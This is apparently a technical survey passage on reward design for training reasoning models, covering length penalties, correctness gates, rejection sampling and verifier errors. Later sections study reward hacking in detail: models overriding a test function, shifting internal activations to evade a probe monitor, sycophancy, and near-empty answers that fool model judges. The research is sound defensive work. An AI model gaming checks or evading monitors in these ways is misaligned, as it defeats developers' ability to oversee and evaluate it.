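Another run by Lee and colleagues is evidence against the idea that constant rewards for wrong answers are enough. They used a reward like the one in *GRPO-LEAD* (Zhang and Zuo, 2025), which gives every wrong answer −1, whatever its length, and gives shorter correct answers a higher reward. Accuracy fell to 55.8% and the average response length fell to 1,005 tokens.

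#### The ACOER remedy

Lee and colleagues propose the Adaptive Correct-Only Efficiency Reward, or ACOER. A wrong answer gets no length term, and a correct one gets

1 + α·ln(1 + 5(1 − ℓ/B)) / ln 6

The bonus equals α for an answer of length zero and zero for one of length B. The budget B is 85% of the running average length of correct answers, but never below 512 tokens, so it shrinks as the model becomes more concise. The weight α starts at 0.02. After 200 steps, the training code starts raising it by 2% at a time while accuracy holds and cutting it by 5% if accuracy has dropped by 2 points or more over a 100-step window.

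The control on α can protect accuracy only in groups that mix correct and incorrect answers, because α cancels when every answer is correct. The budget may matter more. As printed, the formula is undefined for a correct answer more than 2% longer than the running average, because it takes the logarithm of zero or a negative number, so the code must limit the bonus somehow. If every answer over budget gets no bonus, a group whose correct answers are all over budget creates no pressure to shorten them.

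After 1,200 steps, ACOER scored 88.4% on MATH-500 with 2,134 tokens, 62% fewer than the starting model used. GRPO with no length reward scored 88.8% with 4,091 tokens at step 1,000. On the hardest fifth of difficulty levels, ACOER's accuracy fell from 78.4% to 74.6%. The result is promising, but it comes from a single run. One of the two runs with a fixed correct-only bonus also avoided collapse, so showing that ACOER is more stable would take several seeds of each method.

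Stopping early would also have avoided much of the damage. ReCut, one of the compared methods, ended at 65.6% accuracy, but at step 400 it had 87.6% with 2,487 tokens, close to ACOER's final result. A developer who evaluates accuracy every 200 steps, as Lee and colleagues did, can keep the last good checkpoint.

### A case where responses grew longer instead

Han and colleagues found a different failure when they rewarded brevity in wrong answers. Their method, Just-Enough Thinking (JET), adds shortened versions of the model's own reasoning to each training group. It asks the model for three full answers, then creates nine more by cutting the reasoning in each at 25%, 50% and 75% and prompting for an answer. Only correct answers earn the length reward, and the shortest correct answer earns the most.

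They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model with this reward and with a version that also covers wrong answers, then tested both on five mathematics benchmarks.

| Length reward | Average accuracy | Average tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 58.9% | 4,765 |
| None | 62.4% | 3,974 |
| Correct answers only | 63.3% | 2,710 |
| All answers | 60.2% | 4,658 |

When the brevity reward applied to every answer, the model's answers barely got shorter, and its accuracy was 3.1 points lower than when the reward applied only to correct answers. Han and colleagues attribute this to conflicting signals, since a short wrong answer and a long correct one can get similar rewards. By their formula, excluding the format reward, the shortest wrong answer could score higher than the longest correct one, at about 1.19 against 0.95.

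This explains why accuracy suffered, but not why responses stayed long. The rest of the experiment is also hard to interpret. Raising the length weight from 1.0 to 1.5, with a slightly higher accuracy weight, increased the average length from 2,710 to 4,482 tokens. Such a large change from small adjustments could partly reflect differences between runs. Training also lasted only 100 steps, whereas most of Lee and colleagues' runs took 600 or more to collapse. Both studies find that the length reward should not reach wrong answers, but they disagree on what happens if it does.

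### GR³ in training

The GR³ paper compared its product with other length controls after 800 training steps. The scores are percentages, and the token counts are averages.

| Method | AIME24 score | AIME24 tokens | MATH500 score | MATH500 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO, no length control | 41.0 | 12,885 | 87.2 | 5,788 |
| Fixed limit of 4,000 tokens | 32.5 | 3,419 | 86.5 | 1,438 |
| Fixed limit of 8,000 tokens | 34.8 | 6,684 | 87.6 | 2,918 |
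| Arora and Zanette, weight 0.01 | 41.4 | 9,544 | 76.0 | 1,349 |
| Arora and Zanette, weight 0.2 | 41.3 | 10,412 | 60.5 | 1,265 |
| GR³ | 44.0 | 8,760 | 88.7 | 2,405 |

The fixed limits worked on the easier benchmark but lowered accuracy by 6 to 8 points on AIME24, where solutions need more tokens. Arora and Zanette's penalty worked on AIME24 but severely reduced accuracy on the easier benchmark. Kimi k1.5's term led to a collapse, so the paper reports no scores for it. Only GR³ shortened answers on both benchmarks without losing accuracy. Its 3-point lead over GRPO on AIME24 corresponds to about one of the competition's 30 problems, so the evidence that GR³ saves tokens is much stronger than the evidence that it improves reasoning.

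The paper attributes the failure on easy problems to how Arora and Zanette measure length. Their formula divides by the standard deviation of the lengths, which becomes very small when the model answers an easy problem in nearly the same way each time. Suppose the answers have an average length of 300 tokens and a standard deviation of 10. With a weight of 0.2, the reward for an answer of 310 tokens is then 0.09 lower than for one of 290. GR³ divides by the average length instead, so the same difference in length lowers the reward by about 0.01.

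That can't explain the run with a weight of 0.01, where the difference in reward would be only 0.005 and accuracy on MATH500 still fell to 76.0%. All-correct groups are a better explanation, because GRPO magnifies even tiny reward differences within them. GR³ drops these groups from training, which may have protected its accuracy as much as its formula did. Training with Arora and Zanette's penalty but without the all-correct groups would separate the two effects.

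In longer runs with the 7-billion-parameter model, GR³ scored 60.1 on AIME24 with 7,923 tokens, while GRPO scored 57.1 with 11,079. On the LiveCodeBench programming test, GR³ used 32% fewer tokens than GRPO but scored slightly lower (41.6 against 42.4). In the chat experiment where GRPO doubled the length of Qwen3-8B's answers, GR³ kept them at 1,178 tokens and scored 92.8 on the benchmark, while GRPO scored 90.6.

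Four published models trained to reason briefly all scored below their 7-billion-parameter starting model on AIME24, but this is weaker evidence because other groups trained them with different data and settings. One of the four, LC-R1, was trained with a length bonus only for correct answers. Its accuracy on MATH500 also fell from 92.0% to 87.6% in Han and colleagues' tests. Rewarding brevity only in correct answers therefore doesn't guarantee that accuracy will hold.

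### What a correctness gate leaves open

The gate doesn't check how the model reached a correct answer, or whether a shorter answer will still be correct on the next attempt.

On easy problems, every answer in a group may be correct, and the reward then keeps pushing the policy towards shorter answers and shallower reasoning until some fail. The GR³ paper gives an example from Arora and Zanette's method. Asked to rotate the complex number 7 + 2i by 90 degrees, the trained model wrote one garbled line of reasoning and answered −2i instead of −2 + 7i.

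Peng, Ouyang and colleagues (2026) saw the same pattern with a linear length penalty in *Think Dense, Not Long*. The penalty cut a 1.5-billion-parameter model's answers on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, from 1,700 tokens to 224, and accuracy fell from 86.9% to 77.2%.

**The same pressure on hard and easy prompts.** A fixed weight on the length penalty that is mild enough for hard problems may leave easy answers too long, while a stronger one may remove reasoning that hard problems need. GR³ adjusts the length budget to each prompt by using the group's average length, but the relative pressure stays the same, so an answer twice as long as the average gets the same factor whether the average is 300 tokens or 8,000.

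A correct guess is usually shorter than a derivation, so the length term ranks it higher. Zhang and Zuo found that with a yes-or-no correctness reward, the chance of a correct answer rose while the number of problems the model solved in every attempt tended to fall. Adding a length reward accelerated this trend. They argue that a model with limited space to answer learns to guess because a guess can be rewarded and an unfinished answer can't.

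Their remedy is to give wrong answers a reward of −1. If a correct answer earns about 1 and the model is right with probability p, a guess earns 2p − 1 on average, which is positive only when p is above one half. Under GRPO, however, the sign of the raw reward doesn't matter. An unfinished answer counts as wrong and also gets −1, so even a poor guess is better than not answering. The threshold of one half would apply only if the model could decline to answer and earn 0.

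The penalty probably also helped by doubling the gap between correct and wrong answers, which roughly halves the relative weight of length in mixed groups. This fits the results on AIME24, where accuracy rose from 45.8% to 47.0% and answers grew from 5,323 to 6,104 tokens.

### Scaling the pressure to difficulty

To relax the length pressure on hard prompts, the training code needs a measure of difficulty. *Fast on the Easy, Deep on the Hard* (Ling, Chen and colleagues, 2025) uses answer length. A correct answer of ℓ tokens earns 1 + α/√ℓ and a wrong one earns 0, so the bonus shrinks as answers get longer. With α = 4, an answer of 300 tokens earns 0.068 more than one of 600, while an answer of 7,000 tokens earns only 0.008 more than one of 10,000.

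The training algorithm, RLOO, compares each reward with the average of the group's other rewards and doesn't divide by the standard deviation. GRPO does divide by it, which would cancel much of the fading in a group where every answer is correct. A weakness is that length is a poor measure of difficulty in a verbose model. If the model uses 8,000 tokens on an easy question, the reward barely encourages shorter answers.

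On AIME24, a 7-billion-parameter model trained with this reward scored 55.7% with 9,056 tokens, while the same model trained with Arora and Zanette's penalty scored 48.7% with 9,721. With this reward, the model used 218 tokens on GSM8K instead of 1,629, but accuracy fell from 92.6% to 90.1%. Each figure is an average over three training runs. Ling and colleagues trained only on GSM8K, so the AIME24 result shows how the model performs on hard problems after training on easy ones. It doesn't show how the rule behaves when the training set includes hard problems.

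#### Using the pass rate

The 2026 method of Peng and colleagues, Dynamic Decoupled Conditional Advantage (DDCA), measures difficulty by the share of sampled answers that are correct. For a group of N answers, n of them correct, it calculates

A = (c − average c of the other answers) − β·(n/N)·(s − average s of the other correct answers)

where s is a length score from 0 to 1 that rises with length relative to the other correct answers. Wrong answers have no length term.

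Suppose β is 0.3 and two of eight answers are correct, with length scores of 0.27 and 0.73. Correctness gives each of the two an advantage of 0.86, and length adds or subtracts about 0.035. If all eight are correct, the correctness part is zero and the length term applies at full strength. But because the method doesn't divide by the standard deviation, an answer one standard deviation longer than average gets only about −0.08, where GRPO would give it −1. A small β therefore has only a small effect even on easy prompts, where the other methods' weights stopped working.

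Peng and colleagues also say that comparing a correct answer with the whole group is unfair, because wrong answers have no length penalty and lower the average. In their formula for a linear penalty γℓ without normalization, the advantage of a correct answer rearranges to

(1 − n/N)·(1 − γ·L_c) − γ·(ℓ − L_c)

where L_c is the average length of the correct answers. The comparison between short and long correct answers, in the second part, is unaffected. What shrinks is the advantage that correct answers have for being correct. If their average penalty γ·L_c is 0.3, that advantage is 30% smaller, and the loss is largest on prompts that need long solutions.

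The main test used a 1.5-billion-parameter model and the 2025 edition of AIME. The first row is the starting model.

| Version | AIME25 accuracy | AIME25 tokens | MATH500 accuracy | MATH500 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 21.9% | 12,158 | 85.0% | 4,662 |
| Full method | 26.5% | 9,616 | 86.2% | 3,248 |
| Without scaling by pass rate | 21.9% | 8,992 | 86.3% | 3,044 |
| Lengths compared across the whole group | 25.4% | 11,111 | 86.5% | 3,973 |

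Scaling by the pass rate appears to preserve accuracy on hard problems, while comparing lengths only among correct answers mostly saves tokens. The 4.6-point gain from scaling amounts to fewer than two problems out of 30, although each score averages 16 attempts per problem. On a second model, already trained with reinforcement learning, the full method cut the average length by 26% relative to RLOO without a length reward, but its AIME25 accuracy was 29.8%, compared with 31.1% for the starting model.

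#### Giving hard prompts larger updates

Zhang and Zuo keep the length reward unchanged and change the size of the update. They multiply a positive advantage by a weight that is about 1.5 when few answers are correct and 0.48 when all are, so a rare correct answer to a hard problem has more influence. They weight negative advantages the opposite way, using 1.5 when all answers are correct, to discourage mistakes on easy problems. But when all answers are correct, the negative advantages belong to the longer correct answers, so the method pushes away from these about three times as hard as it pushes towards the shorter ones.

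In their tests, adding the weights raised accuracy from 43.8% to 45.8% on AIME24 and from 30.8% to 32.5% on AIME25, with little change in length. Each gain again amounts to less than one problem.

Under DDCA, the length term shrinks with the pass rate, so a low pass rate also weakens the reward for lucky guesses. This helps only if guesses are rarely right. On a yes-or-no question, a model that always guesses is right half the time, so the length term keeps about half its strength and still favours the shortest guess.

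## Discarding failing samples instead of scoring them

Gates, switches and correct-only bonuses all give a low reward to a response that fails a check. A developer can instead discard the response. The pipeline samples K responses to a prompt, drops any that fail a check, ranks the rest by another signal, such as a reward model's score or brevity, and keeps the best one.

Best-of-n sampling generates n responses to each prompt and gives the user the highest-scoring one, so every answer takes n times as much computation to generate. Rejection-sampling fine-tuning uses the selected response as a training example instead, and later answers need only one sample each.

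Suppose that of 16 answers to a maths question, nine are wrong and two of the other seven break the format. The reward model then chooses among the remaining five. Wrong answers are removed before the ranking, so they can't win on style, and the developer doesn't have to weigh correctness against style. But a bad response that passes the checks is judged on the ranking signal alone and may well win. Ranking also ignores the size of the differences. The shortest of five correct answers wins whether it is five tokens shorter than the next or 5,000, so ranking by length favours short answers as strongly as GRPO does when every answer in a group is correct.

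### From one check to several

*STaR* (2022), short for Self-Taught Reasoner, used a single check, keeping only solutions with the right answer. A model sees a few worked examples, then writes out its reasoning and an answer for many problems. For problems it missed, it sees the correct answer and writes a justification for it. The developer fine-tunes the model on both sets and repeats the process. The starting model has to do better than chance, and GPT-2 was too weak to start the process even on arithmetic. The method also struggles with yes-or-no questions, because guesses are often right and solutions with poor reasoning then enter the training data.

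For Llama 2, Touvron and colleagues ranked answers by reward alone, with no pass-or-fail check, so every prompt kept at least one answer. Only the 70-billion-parameter model generated samples, and the smaller models trained on them. Early rounds used only samples from the previous round's model, and by the third version the model had become worse at writing rhyming poems. The team then added the best samples from all earlier rounds, and they credit this with fixing the problem but give no figures. Selecting samples preserves only the skills that the checks and ranking measure, so other skills can get worse.

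Pipelines from 2026 often add a model judge that reads the reasoning. *From SFT to RL* (2026) trains models to find security flaws in code, a task where the correct yes-or-no answer is easy to guess. A teacher model writes eight analyses of each program, and a judge accepts an analysis only if its explanation of the cause matches the known flaw. *Hy-Embodied-VLM-1.0* (2026), a report on a model for physical-world agents, filters each candidate on three criteria, one of which uses a model critic to reject reasoning that is incoherent, repetitive or not grounded in the image.

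*ActICL* (2026) trains agents to gather examples before answering. It keeps a run only if every tool call is valid, the agent stays within its resource limits, the material it collected is admissible, and the answer gets full marks. *SlimSearcher* (2026) instead ranks correct runs by resource use. It runs a web-search agent four times on each question and trains on the correct run that used the fewest tool calls and tokens, as measured by a weighted score.

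The evidence that training only on passing samples works is mixed. *A Minimalist Approach to LLM Reasoning* (2025) found that RAFT, which trains only on correct responses, performed about as well as GRPO and PPO. It attributed GRPO's main advantage to ignoring prompts on which every response is wrong, rather than to its normalization. *Reasoning Reranking with Semantic IDs as the Sole Item Representation* (2026), a study of recommendation models, sampled eight responses to each of 6,000 prompts and kept the first one that finished its reasoning, gave a valid reordered list, and put the right item on top. No checkpoint of the 1.7-billion-parameter model trained on these responses beat the starting model on the development set.

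### How far a filter moves the model

If a share a of the policy's responses passes, the filter removes the rest and makes each survivor 1/a times as likely. The KL divergence of the filtered distribution from the original is the average of the logarithm of that ratio over the survivors:

KL = Σ (π(y)/a) · ln(1/a) = −ln a

where the sum runs over the passing responses, whose probabilities π(y) add up to a. Keeping 10% therefore moves the distribution by 2.3 nats, the unit that natural logarithms give. Among all distributions in which every response passes, this one is closest to the original, because the filter leaves the relative odds of the survivors unchanged.

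When checks are independent, their pass rates multiply and their shifts add. Four such checks that each pass 70% of responses together pass 24%, which is a shift of 1.43 nats.

Best-of-n sampling has its own formula. If no two responses have the same score, the winner's distribution differs from the original by

KL = ln n − (n − 1)/n

For n = 16, this is 2.77 − 0.94 ≈ 1.8 nats. With normally distributed scores, the best of 16 averages 1.77 standard deviations above the mean, and the top 10% averages 1.75. Ranking gets about the same gain with less drift because it doesn't require every response to be in the top 10%, and the best of 16 falls outside that group about 19% of the time. This is a reason to filter only on properties that every response must have and to rank on the rest.

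The table gives the shift and the share of prompts left with no example at several acceptance rates, assuming ten samples per prompt and the same rate for every prompt.

| Share of samples that pass | Shift of the distribution | Prompts with no survivor among ten |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.7 nats | 0.1% |
| 25% | 1.4 nats | 6% |
| 10% | 2.3 nats | 35% |
| 5% | 3.0 nats | 60% |
| 1% | 4.6 nats | 90% |

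These shifts describe the selected data. A short fine-tuning run moves the model only part of the way there.

### Easy prompts crowd out hard ones

Prompts differ in difficulty, and the filter keeps more responses to the easy ones. If the model passes 90% of the time on a third of the prompts, 50% on another third, and 5% on the rest, then drawing ten samples per prompt would give a training set with the following mix.

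| What the developer keeps | Share from 90% prompts | From 50% prompts | From 5% prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every survivor | 62% | 34% | 3% |
| At most two per prompt | 45% | 44% | 11% |
| One per prompt | 42% | 42% | 17% |

Capping the number of passing samples kept per prompt helps, and *ActICL* keeps at most two. But a cap can't bring back the 60% of hard prompts that have no passing samples. *Optimizing Chain-of-Thought Reasoners via Gradient Variance Minimization in Rejection Sampling and RL* (2025) attributes the problem to giving every prompt the same number of samples, which favours prompts with high acceptance rates.

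*DART-Math* (2024) measured this bias toward easier problems in a published training set that others had built by rejection sampling from MATH, a collection of competition problems. The hardest of MATH's five difficulty levels had the most problems in the original set, but it had the fewest responses in the filtered set, at 10.5%, and more than half of its problems were missing entirely. Models could probably have solved most of the missing problems with enough attempts, since they did so for over 99% of the problems in a test subset of MATH.

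Some developers exclude hard prompts on purpose. *EmbodiedMind* (2026) sorts prompts by whether all, some or none of the samples are correct. It trains on the mixed prompts plus a limited number of easy ones, and drops prompts with no correct samples to avoid tasks far beyond the model's ability. *SlimSearcher* keeps only questions that its agent answers correctly in one to three of four runs. A question with a 50% pass rate passes this filter 88% of the time, but one with a 5% pass rate does so only 19% of the time, because four runs are too few to distinguish it from a nearly impossible question.

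### When nothing passes

As with GRPO, the developer can draw more samples for the prompts that failed. *Dual-Phase LLM Reasoning* (2026) gives every mathematics problem two attempts, gives the unsolved ones ten more, and gives those still unsolved another 100. For a problem with a 5% pass rate, the chance of having no correct solution falls from 90% after the first round to 54% after the second and 0.3% after the third. Such a problem takes about 65 samples on average, while one with a 90% pass rate takes about two.

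Retrying also gives a faulty check more chances to accept a bad solution. If the model cannot solve a problem and the check wrongly accepts 2% of bad solutions, the chance that a bad solution has entered the training set is 4% after two attempts and 90% after 112. Samples accepted after many attempts should therefore get a stricter check than those accepted on the first.

STaR shows the model the answer, which avoids the long search but risks the model writing a justification that would never have led it to the answer. Another option is a trusted fallback, such as the baseline response in Xu and colleagues' mixture-of-judges method. Best-of-n sampling always needs a fallback, because the user is waiting for a reply. A refusal is a sensible default if every sample fails a safety check, but if they all fail a quality check, sending the best one is usually more helpful.

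In long agent tasks, a failed attempt may contain many good steps, so training can keep those steps instead of discarding the whole attempt. In *Step Rejection Fine-Tuning*, Slinko, Zavidnyi and colleagues (2026) trained programming agents on failed attempts as well as successful ones. A model critic graded each step, and training skipped the loss on bad steps but left them in the context, so the model learned to recover from errors without learning to make them. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software issues, discarding failed attempts raised the share of issues solved by 2.4%, while masking their bad steps raised it by 3.7%, to 32.2%. The difference between the two methods is at most about six of the benchmark's 500 tasks, so it could be noise.

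### What a model learns from a discarded response

A developer can also discard responses inside GRPO, which is called screening. The training code removes a flagged response before calculating the group's mean and standard deviation, and the response contributes nothing to the policy gradient. A penalty instead keeps the response in the group with a lower reward, which can make the model less likely to produce it.

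*Steering RL Training*, a research post published on LessWrong and the Alignment Forum on 29 December 2025, compares discarding failing samples with scoring them. It trained Qwen3-4B for 200 GRPO steps on medium and hard programming problems. The prompt said that a function called run_tests() would evaluate the solution, but the model could exploit a loophole by defining its own run_tests(), which replaced the real one. A response counted as a hack if it passed only the model's own tests. Passing earned 3.0 points and correct formatting another 0.5. The penalty for a detected hack was 3.0 points, which left it with 0.5, the same as a wrong answer.

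The post calls the check that flags hacks a monitor. The table shows the advantages in two groups of four when the monitor is perfect, with the hack in bold.

| Treatment | One correct, one hack, two wrong | One hack, three wrong |
|---|---|---|
| No monitor | +1, **+1**, −1, −1 | **+1.73**, −0.58, −0.58, −0.58 |
| Screening | +1.41, **none**, −0.71, −0.71 | **none**, 0, 0, 0 |
| Penalty of 3 | +1.73, **−0.58**, −0.58, −0.58 | **0**, 0, 0, 0 |
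| Penalty of 4 | +1.67, **−1**, −0.33, −0.33 | **−1.73**, +0.58, +0.58, +0.58 |

A penalty of 3 discourages hacking only when some other response in the group earns more. On a problem that the model cannot solve, this penalty has the same effect as screening. A penalty of 4 discourages hacks there too, but it also rewards wrong answers that aren't hacks.

### Results with a perfect monitor

Before training, the model hacked or tried to hack in 0.09% of responses. Without intervention, it found the loophole after about 80 to 100 steps in every run. By the end, it hacked in 79% of responses, and in another 14% it solved the problem but also replaced the test function.

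With a perfect monitor, the hacking rate ended at about 0% with penalties and 0.9% with screening. Both groups of models also solved more problems than models trained without the loophole, a result the post leaves unexplained.

The 0.9% is surprising because screening had removed every hack from training. But a response that replaced the test function didn't count as a hack if it also solved the problem or if it failed its own tests. Such responses stayed in training, and replacing the tests became more and more common.

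Screening out hacks can even make the habit of replacing the test function look useful. Suppose eight responses in a group of 16 replace it, and six of these are hacks, one is a correct solution and one is a failure. The other eight responses include two correct solutions. If the hacks stay in the group and receive the same reward as wrong answers, the responses that replace the tests have a 13% success rate, compared with 25% for the others. Their combined advantage is −1.28, so the update discourages the habit. Screening out the six hacks removes most of the evidence against it. The two remaining responses that replace the tests have a 50% success rate and a combined advantage of +0.87, so the update encourages the habit.

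### Imperfect monitors and the cost to coding skill

The post also tested imperfect monitors. It simulated accuracies of 90% and 70% by flipping some of the perfect monitor's labels. It trained a probe, a small classifier that reads the model's internal activations, and used Claude Haiku 4.5 as a judge. Each combination of monitor and intervention had three runs with different random seeds.

- With the simulated monitors, penalties suppressed hacking better than screening did but reduced coding skill more. The 90% monitor still allowed an average of 15% hacking with penalties, because one of its three runs failed. No penalty run with the 70% monitor went above 20%.
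- The probe was only about 80% accurate during training, yet its penalties brought hacking to 0%. One of its three screening runs broke down.
- The judge's accuracy fell from 67% on held-out data to about 50% during training, although it still caught roughly 85–95% of the hacks. Its penalties gave some protection, but two of its three screening runs ended in hacking. Both interventions noticeably reduced coding skill.

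Coding skill drops because the monitor mistakenly flags some honest solutions. Penalizing an honest solution teaches the model to avoid whatever that solution contained, while screening only wastes the sample. At equal monitor accuracy, models trained with screening solved 2.3 percentage points more problems than models trained with penalties (95% confidence interval 0.3 to 4.3).

The evidence on hacking is weaker. Hacking exceeded 20% in four of 15 screening runs and one of 15 penalty runs. If the two interventions were equally good, a split at least that uneven would occur about a third of the time. Most runs ended with either almost no hacking or 40–60%, so an average over three seeds mostly reflects how many of the three ended in the higher range.

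#### How each intervention fails

The failed penalty run shows how to set the size of a penalty. The monitor catches 90% of hacks, so hacking earns 0.9 · 0.5 + 0.1 · 3.5 = 0.8 on average. A wrong answer earns only 0.5, so the model gets more reward by hacking problems it can't solve. To prevent this, the penalty has to exceed C/r, where C is the reward for correctness and r is the share of hacks the monitor catches. Here that is 3.0/0.9 ≈ 3.3, and at a recall of 50% it would be 6. The post suggests 4.0 for this case but warns that larger penalties would also take more reward away from honest solutions that the monitor flags by mistake.

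Screening fails when the monitor discards too much. Suppose it catches 90% of hacks and wrongly flags 10% of other responses. If 20% of responses are hacks, they make up only about 3% of what remains. If 90% are hacks, a batch of 256 shrinks to about 46 responses, half of them hacks that get the full reward for correctness. In one run with the judge, responses grew to over 1,000 tokens, a length at which the judge was less accurate, and nearly all the responses that passed screening were hacks.

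### The same comparison with ten seeds

Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026), in *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, repeated the work with ten seeds per setting and 400 steps instead of 200. Screening with a perfect monitor failed in four of ten runs. The earlier result is consistent with this, since three seeds would all succeed 22% of the time at a 40% failure rate. Training for twice as long also gave the hacking habit more time to spread. The cause was the same, as most of the responses that passed screening were either correct solutions that replaced the tests or failed attempts to hack.

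When the monitor was a probe, screening had one clear advantage over penalties. Under penalties, the model learned to shift its internal activations so that the probe stopped firing, which did not happen under screening. In some screened runs the model still hacked, using responses the probe had misclassified from the start. With model judges as monitors, screening had no advantage over penalties.

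Stronger penalties suppressed hacking better, but when the penalty rose in proportion to the probe's score and could reach twice the reward for correctness, 40% of runs collapsed into useless output, such as a program that prints a greeting. The probe rarely flagged these responses. *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL* (2026) reports a related problem, in which penalizing the hacks that a monitor can detect left a high rate of hacks that it can't.

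When a probe detects the hacks, Wong and colleagues recommend screening out the samples it flags, with a cutoff low enough to catch failed and partial attempts as well as complete hacks. They tested this on medical questions in which the patient suggests a diagnosis and the model can earn partial reward by agreeing with a wrong one. In a separate test, the probe's cutoff caught 75% of sycophantic answers and wrongly flagged 48% of the others. Screening combined with easier training questions cut sycophancy by 22.4 percentage points, to the level of a model trained without the loophole, and lowered performance by 1.2 points. In a biography-writing task, where the hack is to invent facts, a similar design reduced hacking by only 9 points, and screening did slightly worse than a penalty.

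### Filtering before reinforcement learning

Developers can also filter the fine-tuning examples that the model sees before reinforcement learning. *Countdown-Code* (2026) compared this with penalties during reinforcement learning and with inoculation prompting, which tells the model to exploit the loophole during training and removes the instruction afterwards. The penalties and the prompts all brought hacking below 20%, and larger penalties worked better than smaller ones. Removing the hacks from the fine-tuning data kept hacking near zero throughout reinforcement learning, and the true reward settled at about 0.78.

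Of these methods, only the penalties and the early filter preserved performance on the real task. The early filter runs once and leaves the reward unchanged, but it works by keeping the model from picking up the habit in fine-tuning. In *Steering RL Training*, the model had almost no such habit at the start and discovered the loophole during reinforcement learning, so filtering earlier data could not have helped.

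## Testing a gate for gaming

A gate stops style or brevity from making up for a wrong or unsafe answer, but a response can still exploit the gate's errors. If the gate wrongly accepts a response, it can release the whole reward, so producing bad responses that pass can become the easiest way for the policy to earn it.

### How a small error rate grows on hard prompts

Suppose a gate accepts every good response and 2% of bad ones. If the policy produces a good response with probability p, the share of accepted responses that are bad is 0.02(1 − p) / (p + 0.02(1 − p)). The table applies this to 1,000 responses.

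| True success rate | Good responses accepted | Bad responses accepted | Bad share of accepted responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 800 | 4 | 0.5% |
| 20% | 200 | 16 | 7% |
| 5% | 50 | 19 | 28% |
| 2% | 20 | 20 | 49% |
| 0.5% | 5 | 20 | 80% |

The gate is the same in every row. Most of the responses it rewards on easy prompts are correct, but on prompts that the policy almost never solves, most are incorrect responses that it passed by mistake, so the policy tends to learn exploits first from hard prompts.

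Many checks have a false-accept rate well above 2%. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) surveys 58 studies of verifier errors. In one of these studies, a rule-based checker accepted no wrong answers on MATH-500 and rejected 10.4% of the correct ones, while a language model verifier accepted 33.6% of wrong answers and rejected 16.2% of correct ones. With the language model's error rates, 62% of accepted answers would be wrong even if 20% of all answers were correct.

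As with false rejects, the harm depends on whether the errors follow a pattern. If a check accepts a random fraction a of bad responses and rejects a random fraction b of good ones, good responses still earn 1 − a − b more on average. Gupta and Joshi cite a run in which Qwen2.5-7B reached 72.0% on MATH-500 with the rewards for 40% of the questions flipped, compared with 75.9% with clean rewards.

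But the 2% could also come from one recognizable kind of bad response. Suppose this kind makes up 3% of the bad responses and the gate accepts it two thirds of the time. The policy can learn to write it more often, and once it makes up half of the bad responses, the false-accept rate is 33%, even with the gate unchanged. Writing it increases the expected reward whenever the gate accepts it more often than it accepts an honest attempt. An exploit that works two thirds of the time therefore lowers the expected reward on a prompt that the policy solves 80% of the time, but raises it on one that the policy solves 20% of the time.

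Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, tested how problem difficulty affects gaming. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model with GRPO against model judges, on hard problems (the starting model solved 17%) and easy ones (76%). In seven of 12 matched pairs of runs, the policy exploited the judge only on the hard problems, and in no pair did it do so only on the easy ones. The judges accepted exploits equally often in both sets, but an accepted exploit got an advantage of 1.7 to 2.0 on hard problems and 0.7 to 0.8 on easy ones, because fewer of the other responses in its group passed when the problem was hard.

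One caveat is that the hard and easy problems came from different sources. Another is that Lyu and colleagues had to add the exploits to the fine-tuning data, because only 19 of 174,760 responses from the original model contained one, and a policy can't learn an exploit it never samples. In another study that Gupta and Joshi cite, weak unit tests inflated the training reward by about 8 points, but the false accepts did not grow over 800 steps and held-out accuracy barely moved.

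### Errors in the check itself

The best-known errors of model judges involve responses with no content. In *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge*, Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025) noticed the problem when a training run collapsed into answers of fewer than 30 tokens that their judge kept accepting. They then tested ten near-empty responses on a range of judges that were also given the correct answer. On one general question set, the average false-accept rate was 66% for Llama-3-70B, 51% for Qwen2.5-72B, 10% for GPT-4o and under 1% for Claude 4. Larger judges were often more vulnerable than smaller ones, and neither majority voting nor asking the judge to reason first reliably prevented these errors.

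Zhao and colleagues fixed most of this by retraining the judges. They added 20,000 contentless responses, labelled as wrong, to 160,000 ordinary grading examples. The new judges accepted almost none of the ten test responses and still agreed closely with human graders, but Zhao and colleagues tested them only on fixed responses. Gupta and Joshi describe a later study that retrained a judge in a similar way and used it in reinforcement learning. The retraining prevented all eight collapses that had occurred with the original judge, but a new search still found short responses that the retrained judges accepted 9% to 31% of the time.

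A check's average error rate is a poor predictor of how well training with it will work. In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) trained models on long sums and built errors into an otherwise perfect verifier. When the verifier also accepted answers close to the correct one, the models' accuracy stopped improving early. The researchers then halved the range of accepted errors, allowing only answers that were too high or only ones that were too low. This verifier made fewer mistakes at the start but produced worse models, because it pushed every estimate in one direction.

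In another set of runs, the verifier accepted anything that contained a chosen word. With one word, the policy added it to mostly correct solutions, and accuracy levelled off at 64%, against 86% with a clean verifier. With another word, accuracy fell below 1%, because the word was part of a habit of writing code and making up its output. The effect of a verifier error therefore depends on the behaviour that comes with it.

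#### Scale's study of rubrics

*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026), published by the data-labelling company Scale AI, studies judges that grade against a rubric, a list of criteria written for each prompt. The researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B on medical and science questions. The judge marked each criterion as met or not met, and the reward was the weighted share of criteria met. This reward is a sum, not a gate, but a gate that required every criterion to be met would inherit the judge's errors.

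One set of runs used a weak judge, GPT-4o-mini, and another used a stronger one, GPT-OSS-120B. Three frontier models from different companies graded the same responses for comparison but had no influence on training. At each checkpoint, Mahmoud and colleagues counted the criteria that the training judge had newly credited but all three reference models rejected.

| Training judge | Criteria wrongly credited before training (medical, science) | New credits that the reference models rejected, medical | The same, science |
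|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | 10%, 20% | 39%, rising to 65% | 63%, rising to 75% |
| Strong | 5%, 6% | 15–21%, no upward trend | 19–28%, no upward trend |

With the weak judge, the training reward kept rising while the reference models' score levelled off. On HealthBench, a separate medical benchmark, the policy's score peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450. Larger policies of 14 and 32 billion parameters showed the same rise in wrong credits.

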